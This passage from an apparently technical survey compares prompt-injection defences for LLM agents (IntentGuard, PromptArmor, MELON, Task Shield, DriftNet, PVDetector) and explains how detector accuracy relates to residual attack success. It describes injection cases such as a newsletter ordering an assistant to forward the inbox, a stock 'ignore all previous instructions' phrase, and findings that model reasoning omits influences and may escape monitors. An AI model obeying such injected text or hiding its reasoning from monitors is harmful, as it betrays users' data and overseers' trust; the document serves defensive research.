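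The two AgentDojo figures are the same with and without IntentGuard, corresponding to exactly 75 and 63 of the 97 tasks. This is surprising because the demonstration and the lists change the model's reasoning, so one would expect at least a few tasks to turn out differently, even if the total stayed about the same.

These results don't rule out better attacks. Kang and colleagues mention two papers from around the same time that propose stronger adaptive attacks. Their own strongest test closely resembles the attack in one paper, but they didn't test the other's, which uses reinforcement learning.

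### What each part contributes

The researchers removed or changed parts of IntentGuard one at a time to find out which ones matter. They tested each version with Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo under the PAIR attack, where the full IntentGuard system lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 9.2%.

The attack success rate was about 30% with only the list at the start of the reasoning and just under 20% with only the list at the end. The closing list probably works better because it can include instructions that the model picked up while reasoning, but neither list is enough alone.

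The choice of example also affects the ASR. Kang and colleagues compared the default example, which reports an injected instruction, with two others. One contains no injection and only shows the format of the lists. In the other, the model includes the injected instruction in the opening list but drops it from the closing list because it conflicts with the user's request. All three examples got the model to produce usable lists, and the default gave the lowest ASR. An example of reporting an injected instruction plausibly works better than one of rejecting it because IntentGuard needs the model to report what it plans to do.

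Tracing seems to be the most reliable step. Replacing word overlap with an OpenAI embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, barely changed the attack success rate (9.2% with word overlap, 9.4% with embeddings). Word overlap is probably good enough because the model is told to repeat the instructions rather than describe them. It is also faster.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether tracing finds the right stretch of text. They divided the length of the overlap between the traced and true stretches by the total length the two cover. If the true instruction is 20 words and tracing finds 19 of them and nothing else, the result is 0.95. Across nine combinations of window size and threshold, the results ranged from 0.973 to 0.990, so an operator doesn't have to tune these settings carefully, at least for data like AgentDojo's.

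### Instructions that the model followed but didn't list

If tracing is nearly perfect, most of the remaining successful attacks probably come from incomplete lists, because IntentGuard can't trace an instruction that the model follows but doesn't list.

Kang and colleagues measured how often this happens. AgentDojo records the user's instructions and the injected ones, and a small program checks whether the agent carried out each one. The team compared this record with the lists Qwen3-32B wrote under PAIR. The table shows the share of all instructions in each group.

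| | Not on the list | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The list matched what the model did for 83.8% of instructions. For another 5.3%, the model listed the instruction but didn't carry it out. Kang and colleagues found that it had tried to but called the tool incorrectly, so they consider the list unfaithful for only the remaining 10.9%.

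That figure overstates how complete the lists are, because the model never carried out most of the instructions in the test. An analyzer that always returned an empty list would be right for 69.8% of them. The model carried out the other 30.2%, and the lists left out about 36% of those (0.109/0.302).

The table pools the user's instructions with the injected ones, so it doesn't show that IntentGuard misses 36% of successful attacks. Each attacked AgentDojo case pairs one user task with one injected task. If the table counts one of each and all the unlisted instructions were injected, about 22% of attacks would have succeeded despite IntentGuard, but only 9.2% did. Many of the unlisted instructions were therefore probably the user's own. Leaving those out does no direct harm, but it shows that the list is an incomplete record of what the model is about to do.

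Changing IntentGuard's threshold can't recover an instruction missing from the list, because the threshold only affects how listed instructions are traced. Kang and colleagues suggest adding other analyzers, possibly based on attention or hidden states, to find more of the intended instructions. AttnLocate already does something similar by tracing a tool call back to the text that guided it, without relying on what the model writes.

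### How much written reasoning reveals

The table covers one model in one test environment, but broader research exists on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates several properties that people often group together as "faithful". The most relevant one for IntentGuard is completeness. Reasoning is complete if, once you have read it, the prompt adds little to your ability to predict the model's answer. Reasoning can affect the answer and still be incomplete because it leaves out something in the prompt that also mattered. For an agent, that could be the sentence in an email that led to a tool call.

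A common test is to add a hint to a question and see whether a model that changes its answer admits that the hint influenced it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user and 35.5% for consistency hints.

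One of Young's results is encouraging for IntentGuard, which gets its lists from the reasoning rather than the final answer. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. However, such figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

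*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) compares the effect of the same text in a user's question and in a tool result, which is closer to prompt injection than testing hints in the question alone. The text reveals a preference of the user's, such as a political leaning. The paper examines whether the model's answer follows that preference and whether its reasoning records the decision to do so.

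In one example, a user asks for arguments to raise at a town hall meeting about resettling Afghan refugees. A tool returns some of the user's earlier messages, which are sympathetic to refugees. In its reasoning, the model gpt-oss-120B plans a balanced set of points and doesn't mention the messages or the user's sympathy, but its answer argues only for resettlement.

All 15 models in the study, including gpt-oss-20B, recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. Among answers that followed the preference, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is a bad sign for IntentGuard because indirect injections arrive in tool results.

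Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably help. The gap in unrecorded decisions between tool results and the user's message shrank for seven models and grew for four. For gpt-oss-20B, it shrank only because the model recorded fewer of its decisions about text in the user's message, while its reasoning about tool results hardly changed.

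The study doesn't test IntentGuard's approach directly. IntentGuard writes the start of each list into the model's reasoning, which is harder for the model to ignore than a general instruction. A preference can also influence an answer without the model planning to follow it, while following an order to send an email requires a specific tool call. Gema and colleagues add that their tasks may not require much reasoning, so the models may treat the written text as an optional report.

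According to a short review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A model should therefore find it harder to leave an attack out of its reasoning when the attack takes several steps of planning. But forwarding an inbox may need only one tool call with an address copied from the email, and a capable model can probably do that without writing anything down first.

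It is unclear whether newer models make this better or worse. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models were bad at controlling the content of their reasoning when asked to. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but performance fell with more post-training and longer reasoning. This suggests that a model would struggle to deliberately keep an instruction it intends to follow out of its reasoning.

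The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning was less favourable by the end of the year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. Both are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects this kind of monitoring to become harder as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reach a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), and report that some properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

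Kang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models to list their intended instructions more faithfully, which would also remove the need for the long demonstration. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) offers some support for this. Bakker and Anwar rewarded reasoning that carries more information about the models' output, without using labelled examples or a monitor. Monitoring improved in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also in models without that problem. They didn't train the models to list instructions from tool results, so it is unclear whether this method would close the gap in IntentGuard's lists.

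### When the agent should follow the data

Even a complete list wouldn't be enough to tell which instructions are attacks. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague emailed, the assistant has to follow the email's instructions, but IntentGuard would treat all of them as malicious.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the relevant data as trusted. They also argue that alert mode covers such cases by prompting for confirmation. This seems reasonable for the to-do list, because the user knows about the email in advance and has asked the assistant to act on it.

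IntentGuard works less well when the user can't predict which instructions the agent will encounter. A checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the login page may tell it to fetch a code from the user's email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that such helpful instructions are common in real tasks but rare in the usual tests. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading outside data, so a defence can score well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in that data.

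The test environment AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent needs in order to finish. When there was no attack, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, none with the Protect AI detector and 10% with PIGuard. Both classifiers often mistook the helpful instructions for attacks.

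Li and colleagues didn't test IntentGuard, although one of them, Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote the IntentGuard paper. IntentGuard should do better than these classifiers on instructions that the agent ignores, such as the professor's homework rules. But an agent in AgentDyn has to follow the helpful instructions, so IntentGuard should list them along with any successful injection. In recovery mode, IntentGuard would mask the request to log in, and the agent would probably get stuck at the checkout.

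Alert mode would leave the decision to the user, who would have to answer at least one question in most tasks of this kind. Trusting whole sources in advance would mean fewer questions, but one source can contain text from several people. On a shopping site, the checkout instructions come from the shop, while anyone can write a review, so a single trust label for the whole page would be wrong for either the instructions or the reviews.

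## Guards that check a text or action against the user's task

IntentGuard treats every instruction from an untrusted source as an attack, even if the user wants the agent to follow it. Many other guards compare the text, or the action the agent is about to take, with the user's request. They need no attention weights or hidden states, so they can protect an agent that runs on a closed model. The guards that use the least compute check only the text, without comparing it with the request.

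### Small text classifiers

ProtectAI and Meta both built their detectors on DeBERTa, a family of small open-source models from Microsoft that process text but don't generate it. Each detector takes a piece of text, such as the body of the newsletter in the inbox example, and outputs a probability that the text is an attack.

These classifiers are fast because they are small and need only one pass over the text. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters in its main network, while most language models have billions. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version, a classifier of this size can run before every call to a language model, even without a GPU. Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens at a time, so an application has to split a long email and check the pieces in parallel.

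The training data, which Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes, mixes harmless web text and ordinary prompts with known injections and jailbreaks. Meta added attacks of its own, including some from tests of earlier versions. It also changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The classifier gives each label a raw score, $f_b$ for benign and $f_m$ for malicious, and the energy of an input is

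$$E = -\log\left(e^{f_b} + e^{f_m}\right)$$

Scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of −5.0 and a 99.3% probability that the text is harmless. Scores of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.1 and a probability of 88%. Training now penalizes very negative energies on harmless examples, which keeps the classifier from becoming overconfident on the harmless texts it has seen. On Meta's private set of jailbreaks, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 21.2% to 97.5%, although AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998.

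Prompt Guard 2 looks for text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might make a model follow an unintended instruction, but Meta found the label too broad to be useful.

If a newsletter says to ignore all previous instructions and forward the inbox, Prompt Guard 2 will probably flag it. If it politely explains that subscribers' assistants should forward the inbox to an archive, it contains no override to detect. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a similar case, in which a travel site tells an agent that it can plan a better vacation if it first sends the customer's passport scans to an outside address. Meta doesn't rely on Prompt Guard to catch this. A harmless newsletter about security may also trigger a false alarm by quoting an attack.

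Results on public data also depend on the type of attack. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.3% of the attacks in Gandalf, a set of prompts from a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot, but its F1 score on deepset was only 0.24. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks), so it is low if either is low. Many of deepset's injections probably don't contain an explicit override.

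Meta compared several classifiers on AgentDojo at a 3% loss in utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks, and ProtectAI's classifier prevented 22.2%. DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* gives the corresponding attack success rates as 3.3% and 13.7%, compared with 17.6% without a guard.

The loss of utility can be much larger. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the classifier PIGuard protected an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of the standard attacks by itself. PIGuard lowered the attacks' success rate to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. In *CT0* (2026), a paper about a language model for cybersecurity, a fixed search for suspicious patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with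 42 without a guard.

### A language model that removes injections

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as the guard, with a careful prompt and no extra training. The guard checks each tool result for an injection and copies out any injected text it finds. Because the copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, a program searches the tool result for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them. The program then deletes the match and passes the rest to the agent.

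In the inbox example, the guard model can detect that an order to forward the inbox is unrelated to summarizing a message, even if the order is polite. The assistant then receives the newsletter without its last paragraph. IntentGuard's recovery mode would have the same result, but PromptArmor acts before the agent has formed a plan, so it may remove text that the agent would have ignored. If the guard deletes homework instructions from a professor's email, for example, the student would get a summary without the deadline and might never notice.

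Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four standard attacks. In the attack success rate below, an injected task counts as successful if any of the four attacks worked. The other figures are averages over the attacks.

| Guard | FPR | FNR | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
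| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 missed almost no prompt injections as a guard, even though it was easy to attack as an agent. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap.

How well PromptArmor works depends on the guard model and the attack. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models generally made better guards, and that reasoning helped the mid-sized ones most. But in Kang and colleagues' tests of IntentGuard, PromptArmor did little against the strongest adaptive attack, even with Qwen3-32B as the guard.

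A newer comparison shows that removing the injection can preserve utility. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model that resisted all the existing attacks, so the paper also generated new ones. These succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 7.5% with either PromptArmor or a DeBERTa classifier, but utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had only about 40 cases, and 7.5% would be three successful attacks. Even with so few cases, the difference in utility is too large to be due to chance.

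### Checks on what the agent is about to do

A guard can also check whether an action the agent plans to take serves the user's request. The wording of the newsletter then matters less, because the guard only has to detect that forwarding an inbox isn't part of writing a summary.

Meta's *AlignmentCheck* prompts a language model with a few worked examples to compare the agent's reasoning and actions so far with the user's stated goal. The system stops the agent if they diverge. If the user asks for a summary and the agent reads an injected instruction but still only writes the summary, there should be no divergence to flag.

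With Llama 4 Maverick as the guard model, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of the attacks in a private dataset at a false positive rate of 2.5%. LlamaFirewall, a set of guards that includes AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2, lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. Prompt Guard 2 alone lowered it to 3.3%, so the combined result is weak evidence about AlignmentCheck by itself. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta uses the system in production, but describe the alignment checks as "still experimental".

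OpenAI offers developers a similar guard, described in *Prompt Injection Detection*, that checks each tool call before the application runs it and each tool result afterwards. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to send money to a stranger, the guard blocks the transfer. It also flags the result if a weather tool returns the user's bank balance. It is meant to allow actions that are clumsy but relevant to the user's request.

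OpenAI tested the guard on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained an unrelated or harmful step. At a false positive rate of 1%, the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 98.6% of the conversations with such a step, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught none. In one example, an agent opens the user's bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. That is much easier to spot than an attack that resembles the user's task.

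Task Shield, which Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, tested on AgentDojo, makes the comparison more explicit. A language model extracts the user's goals $T_u$ and every instruction in the agent's messages and the tool results. It then estimates how much each instruction $e$ contributes to each goal $t$, with a score $c(e,t)$ between 0 and 1, and adds up the scores:

$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t)$$

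Task Shield flags an instruction only if its scores for the user's goals add up to exactly 0. Suppose the user wants a summary of a message and a calendar entry for any deadline in it. An instruction to note Friday's deadline might score 0 for the first goal and 0.8 for the second, so it passes. An instruction to forward the inbox should score 0 for both and be flagged. But an attack can pass if the guard model gives even a weak connection to the user's goals a score above 0.

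If Task Shield flags a tool call, it blocks the call, warns the agent, and reminds it of the user's goals. If it flags an instruction in a tool result, the agent still receives the full result with the warning. A false alarm about a line such as "please reply by Friday" would therefore not stop the agent from summarizing the result.

Task Shield can also handle some requests that IntentGuard can't. If the user asks an assistant to complete a to-do list, and the list says to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries, both instructions contribute to the request, so Task Shield can allow them. But contributing to the request doesn't show who wrote an instruction. If a stranger can add an entry to the list, it may seem to serve the request just as well.

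Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the guard, and ran each task only once. Under the strongest of three standard attacks, Task Shield lowered the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%, while the share of user tasks completed rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. Attacks still succeeded most often on the banking tasks, at 6.3%, perhaps because an attacker's payment can look much like one the user wants.

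In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) measured how much it helps to compare an email with the user's request. They started with a detector that combined a word-based classifier with estimates of how far an attack would get, then added signals such as whether an email calls for a tool action that the user never requested. At a strict threshold, these signals raised the average F1 score over five test sets from 0.348 to 0.406, which is still too low for a guard to rely on. The best of five ready-made text classifiers reached 0.216.

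The same study shows that a guard could avoid many alarms by waiting for an action. In LLMail-Inject, 46.8% of the submitted emails got past the defences but didn't lead to a tool call, and only 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted.

### Running a step again without the user's request

MELON tests whether an action depends on the user's request by taking the request away. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent acts on the injected instruction and no longer on the user's. If $a$ is the agent's next action, $u$ the user's request, $h$ the earlier actions and $d$ the data that the tools returned, then after a successful attack

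$$P(a \mid u, h, d) \approx P(a \mid d)$$

During an attack, the data alone is enough to predict what the agent will do, but without one, the action should also depend on the user's request.

At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools. This masked run receives all the tool results so far as a single block of text. MELON then converts the tool calls from both runs into vectors and raises an alarm if a call from the normal run is similar enough to one from a masked run. It ignores the agent's written answers, which may differ even if both runs carry out the same attack.

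The two runs may also act at different times. The normal run might finish the summary before forwarding the inbox, while the masked run, which has no other task, forwards it immediately. MELON therefore keeps every tool call from the masked runs and compares later actions with all of them. The table shows how this should work for different emails.

| Situation | Normal run | Masked run | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
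| Clean newsletter | writes summary | no tool call | no |
| Assistant ignores the injection | writes summary | forwards inbox | no |
| Assistant follows the injection | forwards inbox | forwards inbox | yes |
| User wants a to-do list carried out | pays bill | pays bill | yes, wrongly |

Zhu and colleagues reject a simpler guard that raises an alarm whenever the masked run calls a tool, because it would interrupt the user's task in the second situation, where the attack has already failed. MELON has trouble with the to-do list because the user asked for the action, but its details come from the data. MELON can also miss an attack that only changes the text of the summary, since there is no suspicious tool call to compare.

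On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Zhu and colleagues combined MELON with a defence that adds text to the prompt, and measured an attack success rate of 0.32% and utility of 68.7%. In Shi and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1, 3.2% of attacks succeeded against MELON alone, and the agent completed 58.6% of its tasks, compared with 64.3% without a guard. MELON didn't help against the newer attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, which succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% without a defence, a difference that is probably a single case.

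### Monitoring a whole run

A log of everything an agent did can reveal an attack that is hard to recognise from a single step. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a model of the same name on such logs. It classifies the whole run and labels each step as benign, an injection point, hijacked or a failed injection.

For each step, a fixed language encoder converts the tool's name, the agent's reasoning, the details of the call and the result into 768 numbers. Four more numbers record facts such as whether the action involves an email address outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer with fewer than two million parameters then processes all the steps together.

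In the inbox example, the step that fetches the newsletter would be the injection point, and forwarding the inbox to a stranger would be a hijacked step. If the assistant only wrote the summary, DriftNet should label the fetching step a failed injection and raise no alarm about the run.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared DriftNet with a simple classifier that uses six features, including the number of steps and suspicious keywords. The table shows the share of test-set runs that each flagged.

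| Type of run | Number of runs | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Attack the agent resisted | 218 | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Other harmless | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet improved most on the simple classifier in attacks where the agent followed the injection for a step or two and then returned to the user's task. It caught 98.6% of these attacks, compared with 11.1% for the classifier. DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs, which could help an operator decide which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

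In this test, DriftNet analysed completed logs and blocked nothing, so it has no attack success rate or utility of its own. An operator alerted after a run can easily undo a calendar entry, but can't take back the contents of an inbox already sent to a stranger. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running the same model on unfinished logs so that it could raise an alarm earlier.

DriftNet has more trouble detecting attacks that stay within the user's own accounts. Of the 12 attacks it missed, 11 led to actions that involve no outside address, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder. But in 9 of the 12, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, so some may be errors in the data. Its false alarms included harmless browsing on websites outside the user's known domains.

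Real agents may be much harder to monitor than these runs, which were all generated by a single language model and have at most 11 steps. The test data also contains a shortcut, because runs set in the same fictional company tend to have the same outcome. A lookup based only on the company got 86.9% of the verdicts right, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common verdict. The shortcut can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a run, but it may have inflated the results for whole runs.

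### Restrictions on a single-purpose agent

Some agents have a narrow job, such as answering questions about recipes. For these, *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a message conflicts with the agent's restrictions instead of comparing an action with the user's request. It needs the model's hidden states, so it combines this kind of check with a probe.

To build it, the developer collects about 30 pairs of messages, each with one that breaks the agent's rules and one that follows them. For the recipe agent, a pair might contain a question about recycling and a question about baking a cake. No attacks are necessary. At each layer, PVDetector subtracts the last token's hidden state for the permitted message from the one for the forbidden message, and averages the differences over all pairs. The result is a vector $v$ that represents a policy violation. A new message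 with the hidden state $h$ gets the score

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $v$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. A message with the hidden state (2, 1) scores 10/5, or 2, while one with the hidden state (0, 1) scores 0.8. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of message and flags the input if the total is above a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested a recipe agent on three models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks of any type, with false positive rates of 0.3 to 2.7%. Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's classifier raised no false alarms, but each missed more than 90% of one type of attack, in which the attacker claims that the agent's original job is finished. Attention Tracker missed up to 27% on the Qwen models. In one adaptive test, PVDetector missed no attacks.

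These are direct attacks, in which the user tries to get an agent to do something outside its job, so the study gives no attack success rate or utility for agents that retrieve hostile data. PVDetector may also need new examples for each agent, since it missed about a quarter of one type of attack when Wang and colleagues moved the vectors between a recipe agent and a travel planner, both based on Llama.

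PVDetector would plausibly suit an email assistant whose rules allow it only to summarize messages, because an injected instruction to forward the inbox would clearly break those rules. If the assistant may also forward messages when the user asks, the same instruction describes a permitted action and conflicts only with the user's current request.

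## From detection accuracy to attack success rate

A detector that flags 90% of attacks can let through more attacks that succeed than one that flags 75%. The overall true positive rate weights all attacks equally, but a missed injection harms the user only if the model follows it, so a detector's protection depends on which attacks it misses.

### The formula for residual ASR

Suppose an application blocks every input that its detector flags and passes on the rest unchanged. An attack then works only if the detector misses it and the model follows the injected instruction. The share of attacks that meet both conditions is the residual ASR. It equals the share that would succeed without a detector, multiplied by the share of those that the detector misses:

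$$ASR_{\text{residual}} = ASR_0 \times (1 - TPR_{\text{success}})$$

Here $ASR_0$ is the attack success rate without the detector, and $TPR_{\text{success}}$ is the true positive rate on attacks that would succeed.

The table compares two invented detectors on the same 1,000 attacks, of which 400 would succeed.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 600 that would fail | 600 | 370 |
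| Flagged, of 400 that would succeed | 300 | 380 |
| TPR on all attacks | 90% | 75% |
| TPR on attacks that would succeed | 75% | 95% |
| Residual ASR | 10% | 2% |

The formula gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% for detector A and 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% for detector B. Detector A flags 150 more attacks than detector B but lets through five times as many successful attacks.

Multiplying $ASR_0$ by the overall miss rate is correct only if a detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often. Papers usually report the overall miss rate, but using it here would give 4% for A and 10% for B, which ranks them in the wrong order.

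With only the overall TPR and $ASR_0$, the most one can calculate is a range:

$$\max(0,\ ASR_0 - TPR) \le ASR_{\text{residual}} \le \min(ASR_0,\ 1 - TPR)$$

The attack success rate can range from 0 to 10% with detector A and from 0 to 25% with detector B. With detector A it is 10%, because every attack the detector misses succeeds.

Some papers use the term "attack success rate" for a different quantity. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), for example, defines it as the share of malicious inputs that the detector doesn't flag, which is the false negative rate, and calls this a proxy. This rate equals the residual ASR only if every missed attack succeeds, so it would be right for detector A but would wrongly give 25% for detector B.

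The formula also assumes that flagged attacks never work. This may not hold for a guard that adds a warning or removes part of the text. If a share $q$ of the flagged attacks that would have succeeded still do, the residual ASR becomes

$$ASR_0 \times \left[(1 - TPR_{\text{success}}) + q \times TPR_{\text{success}}\right]$$

Detector B's residual attack success rate rises from 2% to 5.8% when $q$ is 10%. For such guards, it is safer to run the whole system and count the attacks that work, as Kang and colleagues did for IntentGuard.

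### Detection rates on all attacks and on effective ones

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports two detection rates. The attack detection rate is the share of all attacks that a defence flags. The true positive rate is the share it flags of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

In one set of tests, the attacker tried to get an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash to email out a user's passport number. The table shows results for two defences against three automated methods of writing attacks. One defence is a check called self-reflection, and the other asks a separate language model whether there is a prompt injection.

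| Attack method | Self-reflection, all attacks | Self-reflection, effective attacks | Classifier, all attacks | Classifier, effective attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 65.1% | 96.0% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Beam Search | 68.6% | 99.4% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| TAP | 88.4% | 91.3% | 89.0% | 70.0% |

Self-reflection was much better than the classifier at detecting effective attacks, although the two defences look equally good across all attacks. Most of the attacks self-reflection missed would have failed anyway. The classifier flagged 82.1% of harmless emails, so it would have been unusable regardless of how many attacks it caught. Gemini 1.5 is an old model, and the defences behaved differently on Gemini 2.0. But the gap between the detection rates for all attacks and for effective attacks is a problem for any test that reports only one of them.

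The same gap appears in figures from Qin and colleagues, who developed the attention-based detector BASIS. They gave Qwen3-8B 500 attacked sentiment-classification inputs with a basic prompt, and 178 of the attacks succeeded without a guard. Their counts imply that ProtectAI's text classifier flagged 92% of the 500 attacks and that a language model used as a detector flagged 91%. But the classifier missed only 2 of the 178 successful attacks, a residual ASR of 0.4% across all 500, while the language model missed 26, a residual ASR of 5.2%.

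### Five internal signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey's comparison of five internal-state methods shows a similar difference between detectors. They gave the Qwen and Gemma models 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs each. Every input used the same format, with the user task and the outside content in separate labelled fields.

They then let each model respond and used GPT-5.6-luna to judge whether the response did what the attacker wanted. Quoting or describing the injection didn't count. Two judging passes used different instructions, and a third settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Of the 2,000 attacks on each model, 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. None of the detectors were trained on these outcomes.

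The comparison includes Attention Tracker, PIShield, Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, and two methods originally designed for other purposes. The role probe estimates whether the model represents the outside text as a system instruction. J-lens, an interpretability tool from Anthropic, translates hidden states into words that the model may be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how strongly words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" appear in that translation. Their version of J-lens also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't block an attack before the model starts writing.

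The table shows the AUROC of each method, separately for attacks that succeeded and failed.

| Method | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

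The first three methods did better on successful attacks with both models, and the other two did better on failed ones. Most of the differences are well outside the table's margins of error, which are at most 0.032.

Each figure compares either the successful or the failed attacks with the same harmless inputs, so the overall AUROC is an average of the two, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. Attention Tracker's overall score on Qwen is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691, or 0.794. PIShield's is almost the same, but only because 40% of the attacks succeeded. If 5% had succeeded and the detectors had separated each group from the harmless inputs as well as they did here, Attention Tracker would have scored 0.70 and PIShield 0.88. A presence detector can therefore score higher when tested on a more resistant model, even if it is no better at catching the attacks that work.

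### Recognition and influence

Gupta and Tembey explain the split by distinguishing recognition from influence, either of which a score can reflect. Recognition means that the model represents an instruction as suspicious or in conflict with its task. Influence means that the instruction is shaping the response.

Detectors may recognize injections best when the attack fails, because the features that make an injection obvious to a detector can also help the model reject it. In one failed attack from the corpus, a set of meeting notes contained a blunt demand to ignore all rules and reveal the system prompt. Qwen refused and offered to summarize the meeting. In a successful attack, a support ticket contained an "internal note" with a request for administrator web addresses, and Qwen supplied some plausible ones. PIShield's average score on Qwen was 0.856 for failed attacks and 0.594 for successful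 ones.

Attention Tracker is closer to influence because a model has to draw on the injected instruction in order to follow it.

The exposure probe fits this account less well. It was trained on labels for the presence of an injection, much like PIShield, yet it did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that it benefits from reading the hidden state just before the response. But PIShield also reads the final input token, and they acknowledge that timing alone can't explain the difference. The exposure probe was also trained on different data, from AgentDojo. Recognition and influence are useful names for the two patterns, but the experiment doesn't establish what causes them.

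The corpus also includes strengthened versions of attacks that had failed at first, so its success rates don't describe attacks in general. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's gap between the two groups is about the same size on both models, so the strengthened attacks are unlikely to explain most of it.

The format also separates the task from the data more clearly than many real applications do, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. Success was judged from the text of a single response, and getting a model to write that text is easier than getting it to complete a transfer or forward an inbox.

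### Why AgentDojo can still look like chance

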